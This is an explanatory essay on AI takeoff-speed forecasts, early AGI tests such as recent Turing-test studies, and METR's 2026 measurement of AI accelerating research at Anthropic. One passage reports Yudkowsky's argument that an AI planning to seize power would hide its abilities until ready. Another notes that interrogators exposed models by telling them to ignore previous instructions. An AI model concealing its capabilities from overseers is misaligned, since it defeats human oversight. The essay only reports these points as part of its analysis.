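Yudkowsky collected a lot of historical evidence, but it did not fit a single law. Intel's research spending had grown exponentially, but the power of its chips had grown faster. The number of scientific papers was doubling about every 27 years, yet he doubted that the world had changed more from 1970 to 2010 than from 1930 to 1970. He concluded that people should stop picking whichever historical curve suited them and look for a causal model that could explain all the curves.

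Yudkowsky's best argument came from chip design. If each generation of chips became so much harder to design that researchers running on those chips could not speed up progress, then human engineers, whose brains never got faster, should not have achieved exponential growth. A defender of slow growth can reply that the number of engineers rose and that factories take time to build. Yudkowsky allowed for such complications and left the full model as an open problem.

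### Bostrom's formula

Nick Bostrom's 2014 book *Superintelligence* gave the question its best-known form:

rate of improvement in intelligence = optimisation power / recalcitrance

or, in symbols, dI/dt = O/R. Optimisation power is the effort that people and the AI itself put into making it more intelligent. Recalcitrance is how strongly the system resists that effort. Bostrom expected optimisation power to rise sharply as an AI became impressive, first because people would invest in it and later because it would do much of the work itself. He thought recalcitrance might be low around the human level, since the AI could gain a lot by acquiring more hardware or reading the internet.

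But an AI's builders would probably have used such easy sources of improvement already. An AI does not need human-level intelligence to learn from the internet, and developers trained language models on much of it long before the models could do most human work.

Critics also complained that the formula restates the problem. Nobody can measure recalcitrance except by dividing the effort by the improvement that followed, so the equation fits every possible history, fast or slow. It produces a forecast only with further assumptions about how O and R change as the AI improves. MIRI's *Davis on AI capability and motivation*, a reply to a review by Ernest Davis, pointed out that Bostrom offered his equations "for illustration only". One of his example curves reached infinity after 18 months, but he added that its assumption of constant recalcitrance would fail as the system approached physical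 limits, if not sooner. This is a fair defence of the book's mathematics, but the forecast still depends on Bostrom's informal reasons.

*Critique of Superintelligence Part 1*, a 2018 forum post, made the deeper objection that if intelligence is a mixture of many separate skills, the equation has no single variable *I* that drives its own growth. MIRI had already replied to a similar complaint from Davis by turning to Chalmers's version, in which the variable is programming ability. This is a good answer as long as programming ability is the main limit on AI research. Thorstad (2022), in *Against the singularity hypothesis*, argued that Chalmers and Bostrom both relied on scientifically implausible assumptions about the growth of intelligence.

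### A simple growth model

To turn Bostrom's formula into a forecast, suppose that optimisation power divided by recalcitrance varies as some power of the AI's present ability:

dI/dt = c × I^k

This is the equation that tested Yudkowsky's soft-takeoff keyhole, with *c* for the starting speed and *k* for the strength of the feedback. Here *k* is an exponent, not his multiplication factor. Let ability start at 1 and let *c* be 0.5 a year. The solutions are:

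- For k = 0.5, I = (1 + t/4)²
- For k = 1, I = e^(t/2)
- For k = 2, I = 1/(1 − t/2)

| Years | k = 0.5 | k = 1 | k = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.6 | 1.6 | 2 |
| 1.5 | 1.9 | 2.1 | 4 |
| 1.9 | 2.2 | 2.6 | 20 |
| 2 | 2.3 | 2.7 | infinite |
| 4 | 4 | 7.4 | – |
| 10 | 12 | 148 | – |

When *k* is 0.5, each doubling takes about 41 per cent longer than the last. When *k* is 1, every doubling takes the same time, and when *k* is 2, each takes half as long as the one before. The curves are hard to tell apart during the first year, so an observer with only early data could easily be wrong about which one growth was following.

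Most earlier debaters' views fit on this scale. Solomonoff's infinity point and Yudkowsky's recursive Moore's law both have a *k* of 2. Kurzweil expected Moore's law to stay on course, with the extra difficulty cancelling the extra speed, which puts *k* at 1. Hanson's growth eras also usually have a *k* of about 1, but *c* jumps by a factor of 60 or more when a new era begins. Vinge's half-joking law that software improves only with the logarithm of hardware gives a *k* of 0 if hardware keeps growing exponentially, because ability then rises by the same amount every year. Good never wrote an equation, but his unstated premise requires a *k* of at least 1 if "harder" means harder to improve by a given percentage.

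The model leaves out the question that divided Hanson and Yudkowsky most, which was whether a takeoff would be local or shared. It has only one quantity, which could be the ability of a single AI or of all the world's AIs together.

### Why nothing becomes infinite

Chalmers pointed out that a finite supply of energy alone rules out a literal infinity. But the physical limits are probably far above human level. Yudkowsky noted that nerve signals travel at less than a millionth of the speed of light, and that each operation in the brain gives off about a million times as much heat as physics requires. He concluded that thought could in principle run at least a million times faster. A limit a million times above the starting point would remove only about the last minute of the two-year curve.

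Bottlenecks change the curve much more. Suppose that each doubling on the *k* = 2 curve also requires a month's wait for an experiment or a factory, which no amount of thinking can shorten. The first ten doublings then take two years and ten months instead of just under two years. After that, each doubling takes slightly more than a month, so growth is exponential instead of reaching infinity in finite time. Even so, ability would increase more than a thousandfold in the following year. Someone who rejects infinite growth on physical grounds may therefore still have to accept a very fast takeoff, unless the bottleneck is severe.

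### Christiano's slow takeoff

AI ability has no agreed unit of measurement, so Paul Christiano defined takeoff by its effect on the economy. In *Takeoff speeds* (Christiano, 2018), he called a takeoff slow if world output doubles over a full four-year period before the first one-year period in which it doubles. Under the same definition, an eight-year doubling comes before a two-year one. At the time, world output was doubling about every 25 years.

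Christiano reasoned that people can usually build a slightly worse version of a machine before they can build the machine itself. A slightly worse version of an extremely powerful AI would still transform the economy, so fast growth should come before very fast growth.

History mostly supports him. AI Impacts, a research group, looked for times when world output doubled over some period without first having doubled over a period four times as long. It found one between 4000 and 3000 BC and a probable earlier one around the beginnings of farming, though estimates of output that far back are very rough. In the full text of his *Takeoff speeds report*, the researcher Tom Davidson compared each later doubling with the one before. From 1100 to 1913, the doubling time fell by a factor of two to three each time, and since 1913 every fall had been by a factor of less than two. The pattern is a reason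 to expect gradual acceleration, but none of those economies had machines that could do research.

The word "slow" misled many readers. AI Impacts noted that Bostrom had used it for a takeoff lasting decades or centuries, whereas Christiano's version could be over in a few years. If output followed the *k* = 2 curve, successive doublings might take eight, four, two and one years. His definition counts this as slow, even though output would reach infinity only four years after the four-year doubling ended. The definition counts every *k* up to 3 as slow if growth starts from roughly today's pace.

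The LessWrong post *A slow takeoff might still look fast* gave another example. Suppose AIs can replace people completely and their output triples every year. When AI output rises from 100 to 300 per cent of human output, the economy doubles in a year. Over the previous four years, AI output rises from almost nothing to 100 per cent of human output, and with a little human growth the economy also doubles. This meets the test for a slow takeoff, but annual growth goes from about 7 per cent to 20, 50 and then 100.

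A takeoff that Christiano called slow could also arrive sooner than a fast one. In *“Slow” takeoff is a terrible term for “maybe even faster takeoff, actually”*, a LessWrong writer complained of having long misunderstood "slow" as a claim about calendar time. If early AIs help to build later ones, progress speeds up before anyone reaches human-level AI, whereas a sudden takeoff implies that AI contributes little until near the end. The post proposed "smooth" and "sharp", or a return to "soft" and "hard". One commenter preferred to give a start, an end and a number of years. This is the better solution, because some people used "slow" to mean more than ten years and others more than six months.

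### The 2021 exchange

Christiano and Yudkowsky argued about takeoff speeds in the autumn of 2021, at first through comments on each other's writing and then live in a chat room. *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds*, an essay on the blog Astral Codex Ten, reconstructs the dispute. Christiano was less certain of a slow takeoff than his reputation suggested, and gave a fast one about a one-in-three chance.

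Yudkowsky thought world output was the wrong thing to watch. Regulators might keep self-driving cars off the roads for years after they worked, and an AI planning to seize power would have reason to hide its abilities until it was ready. Output could then stay on trend almost until a catastrophe. This is a strong objection to a definition based on output, though it is compatible with AI itself improving gradually.

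Yudkowsky also doubted that ability would grow smoothly, and again cited the leap from chimpanzees to humans as evidence. Christiano replied that evolution had not been selecting chimpanzees for science or technology, so a small change could produce large gains in those abilities. AI companies, by contrast, were trying to make their products useful and would make any easy improvement they could find. Yudkowsky answered that brains selected for chipping hand axes and outwitting other people had turned out to be general enough for nuclear physics. His example shows that such leaps are possible, but Christiano had given a good reason to expect fewer of them when engineers aim directly at usefulness.

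Christiano argued that an AI that was mediocre at self-improvement would come before one that was great at it. Yudkowsky agreed that this would be true in some sense, but thought the gap might be a month or an hour. He again cited the critical point in a chain reaction, where a tiny change makes an enormous difference. *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds* suggests replying on Christiano's behalf that the feedback had already begun, since programmers were using AI to write code faster. A sudden jump from there would require that better AI hardly help with research until it could do all of it, and Yudkowsky gave little evidence for this.

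Yudkowsky and Christiano had trouble finding anything to bet on, because Yudkowsky also expected steady trends until shortly before the end. Some months later they agreed to bet on whether an AI would win the International Mathematical Olympiad within a few years. Yudkowsky thought this only somewhat more likely than Christiano did, so the result would be weak evidence for either view. After the debate, the estimated chance on the forecasting site Metaculus that Christiano's definition would hold fell by about 4 per cent, to 69 per cent. In a small survey of readers, opinion moved further towards Yudkowsky.

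### Davidson's compute model

Christiano had defined a gradual takeoff without calculating how long it would last. Davidson tried to calculate the length of takeoff in *What a Compute-Centric Framework Says About Takeoff Speeds*, a 2023 report for the philanthropic funder Open Philanthropy. He measured from the point when AI could readily automate 20 per cent of cognitive tasks, weighted by their economic value in 2020, to the point when it could automate all of them, which is about the human level where Bostrom's takeoff began.

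The central quantity was "effective compute", the product of three things:

effective compute = quality of software × computing power per dollar × dollars spent

Doubling the efficiency of software counted as doubling the effective compute. Davidson's best guess was that going from AI that could do 20 per cent of tasks to AI that could do all of them would need 10,000 times as much effective compute in the largest training run, but he thought anything from ten times to a hundred million times was plausible. He based the guess on weak and conflicting evidence. The jump from GPT-2 to GPT-3, two of OpenAI's language models, had taken about 300 times as much training, and he thought two more jumps of that size might be enough. The relation between brain size and ability in people and animals suggested a gap of only about a hundredfold.

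He then estimated how quickly the world would cross the gap:

1. With rising investment but no help from AI, a simple calculation gave about 8 years.
2. A more detailed model, with more of the delays and bottlenecks in human research, gave about 12.
3. When AIs took over a growing share of research and other work, the time fell to about 5.
4. Running the model many times with different inputs gave a median of about 3.

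| Share of runs that finished within this time | Years from 20 to 100 per cent of cognitive tasks |
|---|---|
| 10 per cent | 0.8 |
| 50 per cent | 2.9 |
| 90 per cent | 12.5 |

Davidson expected superintelligence less than a year after AI could do all cognitive tasks, because by then AI would have increased the effort going into software research more than tenfold. This last stage would be a hard takeoff by LessWrong's definition, even though it came at the end of a gradual process. *Davidson on takeoff speeds*, another essay on Astral Codex Ten, compared the forecast to the face of Mount Everest, which is continuous but steep.

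The results depended heavily on the returns to research. From historical data, Davidson estimated that each doubling of cumulative research spending brought about five doublings of computing power per dollar, and about 1.25 doublings of software quality. Suppose AIs did all the research and their output rose in step with the technology they were improving. If *r* is the number of doublings that each doubling of research brings, the exponent in the simple growth model is then

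k = 2 − 1/r

This gives 1.8 for hardware and 1.2 for software. Davidson did not do this calculation, but it shows how much depended on the software figure, which he called shaky. At 1.2, each doubling takes only about 13 per cent less time than the one before. If *r* were below 1, software progress would slow down even with AIs doing all the work.

Growth in his own model stayed finite because research also needed equipment and computing power for experiments. He guessed that an unlimited number of AIs with no additional equipment could raise world output only about sixfold, though they might speed up hardware research a hundredfold.

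Davidson also left out the supply of training data and most of the delays in putting new systems to use. He adjusted for such gaps by judgment, keeping a median takeoff time of three years but giving a 10 per cent chance that it would take less than four months and another 10 per cent chance that it would take more than twenty years. The model assumed that AI would improve continuously as people put more effort into research, so it could not be used to test Yudkowsky's claim that one more small improvement might change everything.

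## How recent AI systems fare on the early tests, 2014–2026

Davidson timed a takeoff from the point when AI could do a fifth of cognitive tasks. Earlier writers had mostly started from "human level", and the early tests were supposed to show when a machine had reached it. Machines have now passed some of those tests, and people disagree about what that shows.

### From Eugene Goostman to GPT-4.5

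In June 2014 the University of Reading announced that a chatbot called Eugene Goostman had passed the Turing test. In five-minute conversations, it had convinced a third of the judges that it was human. The organisers had set the pass mark at 30 per cent, the figure in Turing's forecast for about the year 2000, although Turing never said that a machine reaching it would pass.

Goostman posed as a 13-year-old boy who spoke English as a second language. The Daily Dot quoted Kurzweil complaining that this amounted to a restriction, and that naive judges are easy to fool in five minutes. He was right, since Goostman, like PARRY and Weintraub's whimsical program, played a character whose failures to understand seemed natural. According to *How hard should the Turing test be?* (2014), Kurzweil expected a long period of dubious claims that programs had passed the test.

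Cameron Jones and Benjamin Bergen, cognitive scientists at UC San Diego, have produced much better evidence. In *People cannot distinguish GPT-4 from a human in a Turing test* (2024), each judge talked to one witness, either a person or a program. Judges thought OpenAI's GPT-4 was human 54 per cent of the time, compared with 67 per cent for real people and 22 per cent for ELIZA. But a judge in this kind of test can call every witness human. In Turing's game, the judge must choose between a person and a machine, and judges in earlier experiments of that kind had correctly identified older language models more than 90 per cent of the time.

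Jones and Bergen then ran the three-party game. They released the first results in March 2025 as *Large Language Models Pass the Turing Test* and the final version in 2026 as *Large language models pass a standard three-party Turing test*. They recruited 126 undergraduates and 158 people from Prolific, a website that pays people to take part in research. Each participant played four rounds as the interrogator and four as the human witness. Interrogators typed to a person and a program at the same time, on a split screen, for up to five minutes, then said which was the person, how sure they were and why. The results cover 1,023 games, with a median of eight messages each.

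Jones and Bergen instructed all the language models to convince the interrogator that they were human, and gave them some recent news and facts that participants would know, such as what the study paid. In some games they also gave the models the persona of an introverted young person who knows internet culture and uses slang. They had chosen this persona after trying five prompts on seven models. The table gives the percentage of games in which the interrogator picked the program as the human. LLaMa is a model from Meta.

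| Program | Undergraduates | Prolific | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.5 with persona | 69 | 76 | 73 |
| LLaMa-3.1-405B with persona | 45 | 65 | 56 |
| LLaMa-3.1-405B without persona | 26 | 47 | 38 |
| GPT-4.5 without persona | 28 | 42 | 36 |
| ELIZA | 18 | 27 | 23 |
| GPT-4o without persona | 17 | 25 | 21 |

An interrogator guessing at random would pick the program as the human half the time, so GPT-4.5 with the persona did better than the people it was competing against. Jones and Bergen suggest that interrogators choose whoever best fits their idea of a person, and that the human witnesses might have done as well if someone had also told them to play an introvert who uses slang.

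Turing's forecast came true about 25 years late, with results well above his threshold of 30 per cent. That threshold was low, since even ELIZA, a 1960s program, nearly reached it with the Prolific participants.

Five minutes is short, so Jones and Bergen repeated the experiment with 205 new participants and a fixed fifteen minutes. They used GPT-5 because OpenAI had withdrawn GPT-4.5. GPT-5 won 59 per cent of its games, LLaMa won 56 per cent, and ELIZA fell to 17 per cent. The extra time helped people recognise ELIZA as a machine, but they still couldn't reliably recognise GPT-5 or LLaMa as one.

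Few interrogators used the time as Turing had imagined. They made small talk in 61 per cent of the five-minute games and asked about knowledge or reasoning in only 12 per cent. They were most accurate when they typed something bizarre or told the witness to ignore its previous instructions. Few people tried either tactic, and those who did may have been better at the game. But Weintraub had suggested in 1991 that typing gibberish could unmask his own program, and the Loebner contest's rules forbade it.

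These results support French's complaint that the test measures resemblance to people more than intelligence. GPT-4o could do far more than ELIZA, yet without a persona it did no better on the test. Some participants chose ELIZA as the human because they thought no AI would be so rude. In UC San Diego's *AI Can Seem More Human Than Real Humans*, Benjamin Bergen makes much the same point as French and adds that the models won partly by making the kind of mistakes people make.

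French's prediction has still failed with ordinary judges, though the judge he described, who would have survey results to draw on, would be harder to fool. Jones and Bergen didn't specially recruit experts or reward interrogators for being right, so it isn't known how much better a determined judge would do.

### The Kurzweil–Kapor bet

Kurzweil and the software entrepreneur Mitchell Kapor agreed on a much harder version in 2002. Kurzweil bet that a computer would pass the Turing test by the end of 2029, and Kapor bet that none would. The loser will give $20,000 to the winner's chosen charity, which is the Electronic Frontier Foundation for Kapor and the Kurzweil Foundation for Kurzweil (Kapor and Kurzweil, 2002, *Bet 1*).

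Kurzweil (2002), in *A wager on the Turing test*, sets out the rules. Each man appoints one member of a committee, and those two choose a third. The committee picks three judges, and three human competitors whom the judges don't know. Each judge interviews the computer and the three people by text for two hours apiece, which makes 24 hours of interviews in one trial. Everyone may lie about their life history. The computer has to meet two conditions:

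- At least two of the three judges say that it is human.
- The judges rank all four competitors from least to most human, and the computer's median rank is at least as high as that of two of the three people.

A computer could fail the second condition even if the judges couldn't tell it from the people at all, because chance would often put it third or fourth. The rules also require at least three trials in a session but don't set the number the computer has to pass, so the committee would have to decide that.

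As of December 2026, there is no sign that anyone has held an official session or that Kapor has conceded. In September, the Hungarian news site ma.hu reported that Kurzweil was standing by his 2029 forecast. In October 2025, Metaculus forecasters gave him an 85 per cent chance of winning, in response to Barnett's (2020) question *Before 2030, will an AI complete the Turing Test*.

That seems reasonable. A fifteen-minute chat with a volunteer is weak evidence of how a model would do in two hours with a judge chosen by a committee, but current models can easily keep a conversation going for that long. One practical obstacle is that whoever calls for a session before the final one in 2029 has to pay for it. Another is that AI companies mostly train their models to be useful assistants, so somebody would have to do some work to make one pass for a person.

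### Desk work and manual work

Most of the other early tests mixed mental and physical tasks. In Scientific American's *In the Race to Artificial General Intelligence, Where’s the Finish Line?*, the computer scientist Melanie Mitchell explains that common definitions of AGI stopped including physical tasks when it became obvious that machines would keep struggling to handle objects. "AGI" came to mean mastery of cognitive tasks, and then anything a person could do at a computer with an internet connection.

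On Nilsson's employment test, AI systems do better at desk jobs than at manual ones. AI agents can now do much of a computer programmer's work, including many tasks that would take a skilled person a day or more, and much of a paralegal's reading and drafting. But Nilsson's list also includes dishwasher and roofer's helper, and no general-purpose robot can learn those jobs at an unfamiliar restaurant or building site as a person would. MIRI suggested using an exam for each job to measure the fraction of jobs that machines can do, but nobody seems to have done this.

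Andrew Ng, an AI researcher and teacher, has proposed a version for desk work only. *How to Test for Artificial General Intelligence* (Ng, 2026) gives the candidate a computer with a web browser and video-calling software. A judge designs several days of work, such as training as a call-centre operator and then taking calls, with feedback along the way. A machine passes if it does the job as well as a skilled human. Because the judge keeps the task secret, developers can't tune their systems to it as they can with a published benchmark.

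Ng's test keeps the best part of Nilsson's proposal: the machine has to learn a job it wasn't built for. But Ng doesn't say how many jobs or judges the test would need. A machine might do well at call-centre work and badly at bookkeeping, so passing once would not show that it is general. Ng wrote that it would be good if every system failed, because he thinks companies mislead students and executives by using a low bar to claim that AGI is near.

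Goertzel's robot student test requires a robot to attend classes as students do and pass the exams. Language models can do well in exams for many degree courses, though Mitchell shares Davis's doubts about what a machine's exam scores prove. No robot seems to have earned a degree by attending classes, and none is known to have passed the 2012 version of the coffee test.

AI systems have done better on compression. Large language models can predict English well enough to store it in less than the 1 bit per character that Legg and Hutter gave as the figure for people, if the size of the model isn't counted. Hutter's prize does count the size of the program, so a model far bigger than the Wikipedia extract can't win it. Mahoney was largely right that a program that predicts text extremely well can also converse. Legg and Hutter also had some reason for their doubts, since developers had to train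 these models a good deal further before they were much use as assistants.

| Early test | Position in December 2026 |
|---|---|
| Turing's forecast (fool 30 per cent of interrogators in five minutes) | Met |
| Three-party Turing test with ordinary judges | Passed at 5 and 15 minutes, with a persona |
| Kurzweil–Kapor rules | No known official attempt |
| French's judge with survey results | No known attempt |
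| Harnad's robot that can do all that people do | Not passed |
| Lovelace test (the designer can't explain the output) | Depends on what counts as an explanation |
| Compressing text as well as people | Passed, if the model's size doesn't count |
| Legg and Hutter's universal intelligence | Nobody can calculate the score |
| Nilsson's employment test | Much of the desk work, little of the manual work |
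| Coffee test | No known pass |
| Robot college student | Many of the exams, but no known degree |

### The argument over whether AGI has arrived

In February 2026, four academics at UC San Diego declared in a Comment in *Nature* that AI already has human-level intelligence and that the evidence was clear (Chen, Belkin and colleagues, 2026, *Does AI already have human-level intelligence?*). One of the four, the linguist and computer scientist Leon Bergen, is not the Bergen of the Turing test experiments.

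Chen and colleagues began with a common informal definition, a system that can do "almost all cognitive tasks that a human can do", according to *Is Artificial General Intelligence Here?*, a post about their Comment on the philosophy site Daily Nous. They argued that people judge each other's intelligence by behaviour alone and should judge machines the same way. Erika Johnson, in an article for the University of California, describes their three tiers of evidence: basic literacy and conversation, as in the Turing test; expert work, such as gold-medal results in olympiads and PhD-level problems in several fields; and revolutionary scientific discovery, which few people ever achieve. Chen and colleagues thought the best language models had reached the first two tiers. AI systems have since solved some of the most famous open problems in mathematics, so they have arguably reached the third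 tier in that field.

In the Comment, Chen and colleagues also answer a list of objections. One is that language models have no body. They reply that Stephen Hawking communicated almost entirely through text and synthesised speech, and that people would call an alien intelligent if they knew it only by radio. The philosopher Daniel Story answered on Daily Nous that they had defined general intelligence by what humans can do, so they couldn't then dismiss a human ability as an anthropocentric requirement. Chen and colleagues could reply that moving a hand isn't a cognitive task. That would make their position consistent, but their AGI would then be narrower than Gubrud's, which had to be able to run a mine.

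Another objection was that language models don't set their own goals. Chen and colleagues responded by comparing them to the Oracle of Delphi, which answered only when asked. One philosopher replied on Daily Nous that a general intelligence plausibly has to form new goals in new situations, and that Chen and colleagues had barely argued the point. OpenAI's charter also includes autonomy in its definition of AGI: "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work". A machine without its own goals could still start an intelligence explosion if it designed a better machine whenever somebody asked.

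Chen and colleagues were less convincing about errors. They wrote that people also have false memories and assert them confidently. A commenter on Daily Nous pointed out that a philosophy professor can usually say where her knowledge ends, whereas a language model's mistakes are hard to predict. This difference matters a lot to anyone who relies on the answers.

Tim Maudlin, a philosopher of physics, revived Block's table of stored conversations. He argued that because such a table could give the right answers with no intelligence, nobody can infer intelligence from answers alone. People have good reason to trust the inference for other humans, who are built like them, and less reason to trust it for a machine designed to produce human-like text. This is a fair point about evidence. He also said language models prove that an unintelligent system that gives such answers doesn't have to be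 larger than the universe, but this assumes that language models are unintelligent. A language model is far too small to contain Block's table, so it must be working out its answers in some other way.

In *AI and the human mind*, one of the replies *Nature* published, Vannacci (2026) argued that people know how language models work, because engineers built them to predict the next piece of text, and that this explains their behaviour without reference to intelligence. To establish AGI, he wrote, someone would have to show behaviour that the known mechanism can't fully explain. No machine could meet that standard, since some mechanism always produces its behaviour. People would also fail it once neuroscientists could fully explain how the brain produces behaviour.

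Leon Bergen holds nearly the opposite view of how well anyone understands such capable systems. Johnson quotes him as saying "we do not understand why we were successful" in building them. The same disagreement arises over the Lovelace test, where the question is whether knowing how developers trained a model amounts to explaining its output.

The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus and two colleagues wrote another of the replies in *Nature*. In *Rumors of AGI’s arrival have been greatly exaggerated*, Marcus says that claims that AGI has arrived confuse high benchmark scores, which developers can often game, with real-world flexibility. The longer version, *Statistical approximation is not general intelligence*, makes the same charge but accepts that models have solved open problems in mathematics. This is the most useful objection because somebody could check it, for example by running Ng's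 test with many different jobs.

Other critics thought the question was badly posed. Catholic World Report's *No, AI does not have human-level intelligence* (2026) argues that we must settle what intelligence is before asking how to detect it. *Turing cycles* (2026) objects that the Comment moves from "general intelligence" to "artificial general intelligence" as if they were the same.

A few weeks before the Comment appeared, William Rapaport, a philosopher and computer scientist at Buffalo, took a calmer view in *Has AI Succeeded?* (2026). He argues that there are many Turing-like tests rather than a single definitive one, and that the result depends on the judge. A credulous judge has a friendly chat and notices nothing wrong, while an incredulous one probes for weaknesses and finds them. Rapaport compares a pass to winning a television cooking contest, which depends on the judges' tastes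 as well as the food. In his view, language models have passed with the general public but not with most sceptical experts.

Turing predicted that both the use of words and educated opinion would change. Rapaport thinks the use of words has changed but educated opinion lags behind, and the argument over the Comment supports his view. He also thinks people take a model's answers at face value, and that this more practical problem exists whether or not the model has passed.

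### Scores instead of a verdict

Some researchers have tried to replace the yes-or-no question with a scale. Scientific American describes a 2023 proposal from Google DeepMind with six levels, from "No AI" to "Superhuman", and separate ratings for narrow and general systems. The proposal rated ChatGPT as "Emerging" AGI, meaning equal to or somewhat better than an unskilled person at a wide range of non-physical tasks. But it didn't specify which tasks to use or how many a system needed to count as general.

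In *A Definition of AGI* (2025), Dan Hendrycks and colleagues defined AGI more specifically, as an AI whose mental skills are at least as broad and strong as those of a well-educated adult. They divided a leading psychological theory of human abilities into ten areas worth 10 points each and scored two OpenAI models on them.

| Area | GPT-4 (2023) | GPT-5 (2025) |
|---|---|---|
| General knowledge | 8 | 9 |
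| Reading and writing | 6 | 10 |
| Mathematics | 4 | 10 |
| Reasoning | 0 | 7 |
| Working memory | 2 | 4 |
| Storing long-term memories | 0 | 0 |
| Retrieving long-term memories | 4 | 4 |
| Vision | 0 | 4 |
| Hearing | 0 | 6 |
| Speed | 3 | 3 |
| **Total** | **27** | **57** |

Both models are old by the standards of December 2026, so their total scores don't show how capable the best current systems are. The unevenness of their scores is more informative. GPT-5 got full marks in mathematics but none for storing new memories, so it could not learn from one week's work and apply it the next, which would be a serious handicap in a human employee.

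Reynolds (2025), in *From Checklists to Clusters*, objects that adding up the points hides this. A system with no lasting memory and perfect scores on everything else would still get 90 per cent. The 2012 roadmap's measure of progress had the same weakness. A single total makes more sense for people, because those who do well on one kind of mental test tend to do well on others. *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI* (2026) calls it surprising that AI researchers have mostly debated general intelligence without using psychologists' work on this pattern.

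Other writers would drop the single scale. *Artificial Intelligence as Strange Intelligence* discusses the philosopher Susan Schneider's idea of "savant" AI, which is superhuman in some fields and far below people in others. She uses it to criticise the assumption that AI moves in a line from narrow to human-level to superintelligent. In August 2026 *Science* published a proposal by seven researchers, including José Hernández-Orallo, who had devised the C-Test of letter puzzles. According to the summary in CHIA's *Beyond the Turing Test* (2026), the researchers would ask whether a system's strengths and weaknesses suit a particular role, whether working with it makes people more capable or more dependent, and whether its use benefits society overall.

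These are sensible questions when deciding whether to use an AI, but they don't help predict when a takeoff would happen. Schneider's point does help, because it implies that there may be no moment when AI reaches the human level. A savant that was superhuman at AI research could start a takeoff even if it still couldn't make coffee.

### Moving the goalposts

Chen and colleagues think many sceptics keep changing their standards. *Does AI Already Have Human Level Intelligence?* (2026) quotes them dismissing hypotheses that "retreat before each new success" as dogma. Their criticism is sometimes fair, but people can also have good reasons to give up a test once a machine has passed it.

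One good reason is that they objected to the test when no program could come close to passing it. Block published his attack in 1981, French in 1990, and Hayes and Ford in 1995. Kurzweil and Kapor wrote their two-hour rules in 2002, so they can't have designed them to exclude GPT-4.5.

A pass can also show that the test is flawed. Deep Blue mastered chess, which Newell had placed near the core of human intellect, but it could do nothing else. People who then stopped treating chess as a sign of general intelligence had learned that a machine could master it without being generally intelligent. The Turing test now appears to have a similar flaw, because giving GPT-4.5 a persona changed its result by more than the difference between the results of GPT-4o and ELIZA, despite the large gap in ability between those two.

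It is harder to defend someone who accepted a test, saw a machine pass it, and then added a new requirement without saying what was wrong with the old one. The best way to avoid this is to commit to a test in advance, as Marcus did in 2022 when he offered Elon Musk a bet about AGI with a list of specific tasks. Marcus and Wadhwa (2022) report that other people's support raised the stakes to $500,000 and that Musk didn't respond. One of the tasks was to turn arbitrary proofs from the mathematical literature into a form a computer can check. AI systems have since done this for some very hard proofs, and Marcus can't reasonably call the task trivial now.

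The standard for AGI has also become easier to meet. Gubrud's definition covered work in factories and on battlefields, and Nilsson wanted a machine that could learn to help a roofer. Many people who say that AGI has arrived use a definition that excludes such work. AGI has not arrived by the older standard, which covers roughly the whole range of tasks that people can do.

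## Measuring whether AI speeds up AI research, 2023–2026

In 2023, Davidson had to guess how much AI would help the people building it. Companies have since begun to use their models for much of that work, and researchers have begun to measure how much the models speed it up.

### From task length to research speed

METR, a nonprofit in Berkeley, California, tests AI models on tasks that it ranks by how long they take a skilled person. A model's "time horizon" is the length of task at which it succeeds about half the time. Clark (2026), in *Automating AI Research*, listed how METR's figures had grown:

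| Year | Model | Time horizon |
|---|---|---|
| 2022 | GPT-3.5 | 30 seconds |
| 2023 | GPT-4 | 4 minutes |
| 2024 | o1 | 40 minutes |
| 2025 | GPT-5.2 | 6 hours |
| Early 2026 | Claude Opus 4.6 | 12 hours |

Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR, predicted in January 2026 that the longest time horizon would reach about 24 hours by the end of the year. By March, in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, Cotra (2026) already thought this much too low. But the estimate for Opus 4.6 was very uncertain, with a 95 per cent confidence interval of 5.3 to 66 hours. METR had few tasks that long, and had guessed how much time a person would need for some of them. In November, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, reported that these capabilities were also getting harder to measure.

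A long time horizon doesn't by itself make research faster. If programming takes half of a researcher's time and an AI does all of it instantly, the research goes only twice as fast, because the other half takes as long as before.

Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, surveyed its staff about how much AI helped them. In a May review, METR (2026) found that the survey provided little evidence about overall risk. The sample was small, the questions were too coarse, and METR's earlier research had shown how hard it is to get well-calibrated answers to such questions. Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* asked what exactly the staff had estimated and how long they had spent estimating it. Someone who produces four times as much with AI may be doing many small jobs that weren't worth doing before, which would speed up research by much less than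 a factor of four.

### METR's eleven weeks at Anthropic

The best evidence so far is in METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). A METR team equivalent to roughly 2.5 full-time staff worked inside the company from 12 August to 29 October. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), the team held about fifteen interviews and studied internal data on benchmarks, training compute, staff numbers and AI use.

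Their main measure was Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, in which the research group Epoch AI combines scores from many benchmarks. They estimated that Anthropic's models had improved 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as between March 2024 and October 2025, with a 95 per cent confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. METR judged overall that progress on well-specified tasks had roughly doubled in speed, but it would not have been surprised by a speedup nearer 1.3 or 3 times.

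The estimate ranged from 1.1 to 2.9 depending on the method of analysis, and fell to 1.4 when METR included models from all developers. METR suggested that Anthropic's earlier figures might have been too low, or that other companies might tune their models more closely to benchmarks. If the earlier figures were too low, some of the apparent acceleration is not real.

METR was confident that faster growth in training compute had not caused the acceleration. It guessed that AI help accounted for most of the current acceleration, perhaps 80 per cent, although other factors had probably contributed in late 2025. On that guess, Anthropic would be improving its models about 1.2 times as fast as before even if AI gave it no help.

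METR found that AI could not yet make highly significant contributions to the central parts of model training entirely by itself, though researchers described "signs of life". That level of ability falls well short of Yudkowsky's 2001 definition of a hard takeoff, in which the AI needs no significant further help from people.

Outsiders can't check most of METR's case because Anthropic redacted more than half of the evidence METR had found most informative, since it might accelerate other developers. The redacted material includes estimates of algorithmic progress and details of bottlenecks, and much of it had several plausible interpretations even for those who saw it. Lorica (2026), in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, reports that METR found no obvious bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration over the next year. That is probably the most important finding for anyone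 interested in takeoff, but readers have to take it largely on trust.

METR received no compensation from Anthropic other than free use of Anthropic's models for the work. It also acknowledged that criticising redactions could affect its future access to companies, which gave it some reason to soften its criticism.

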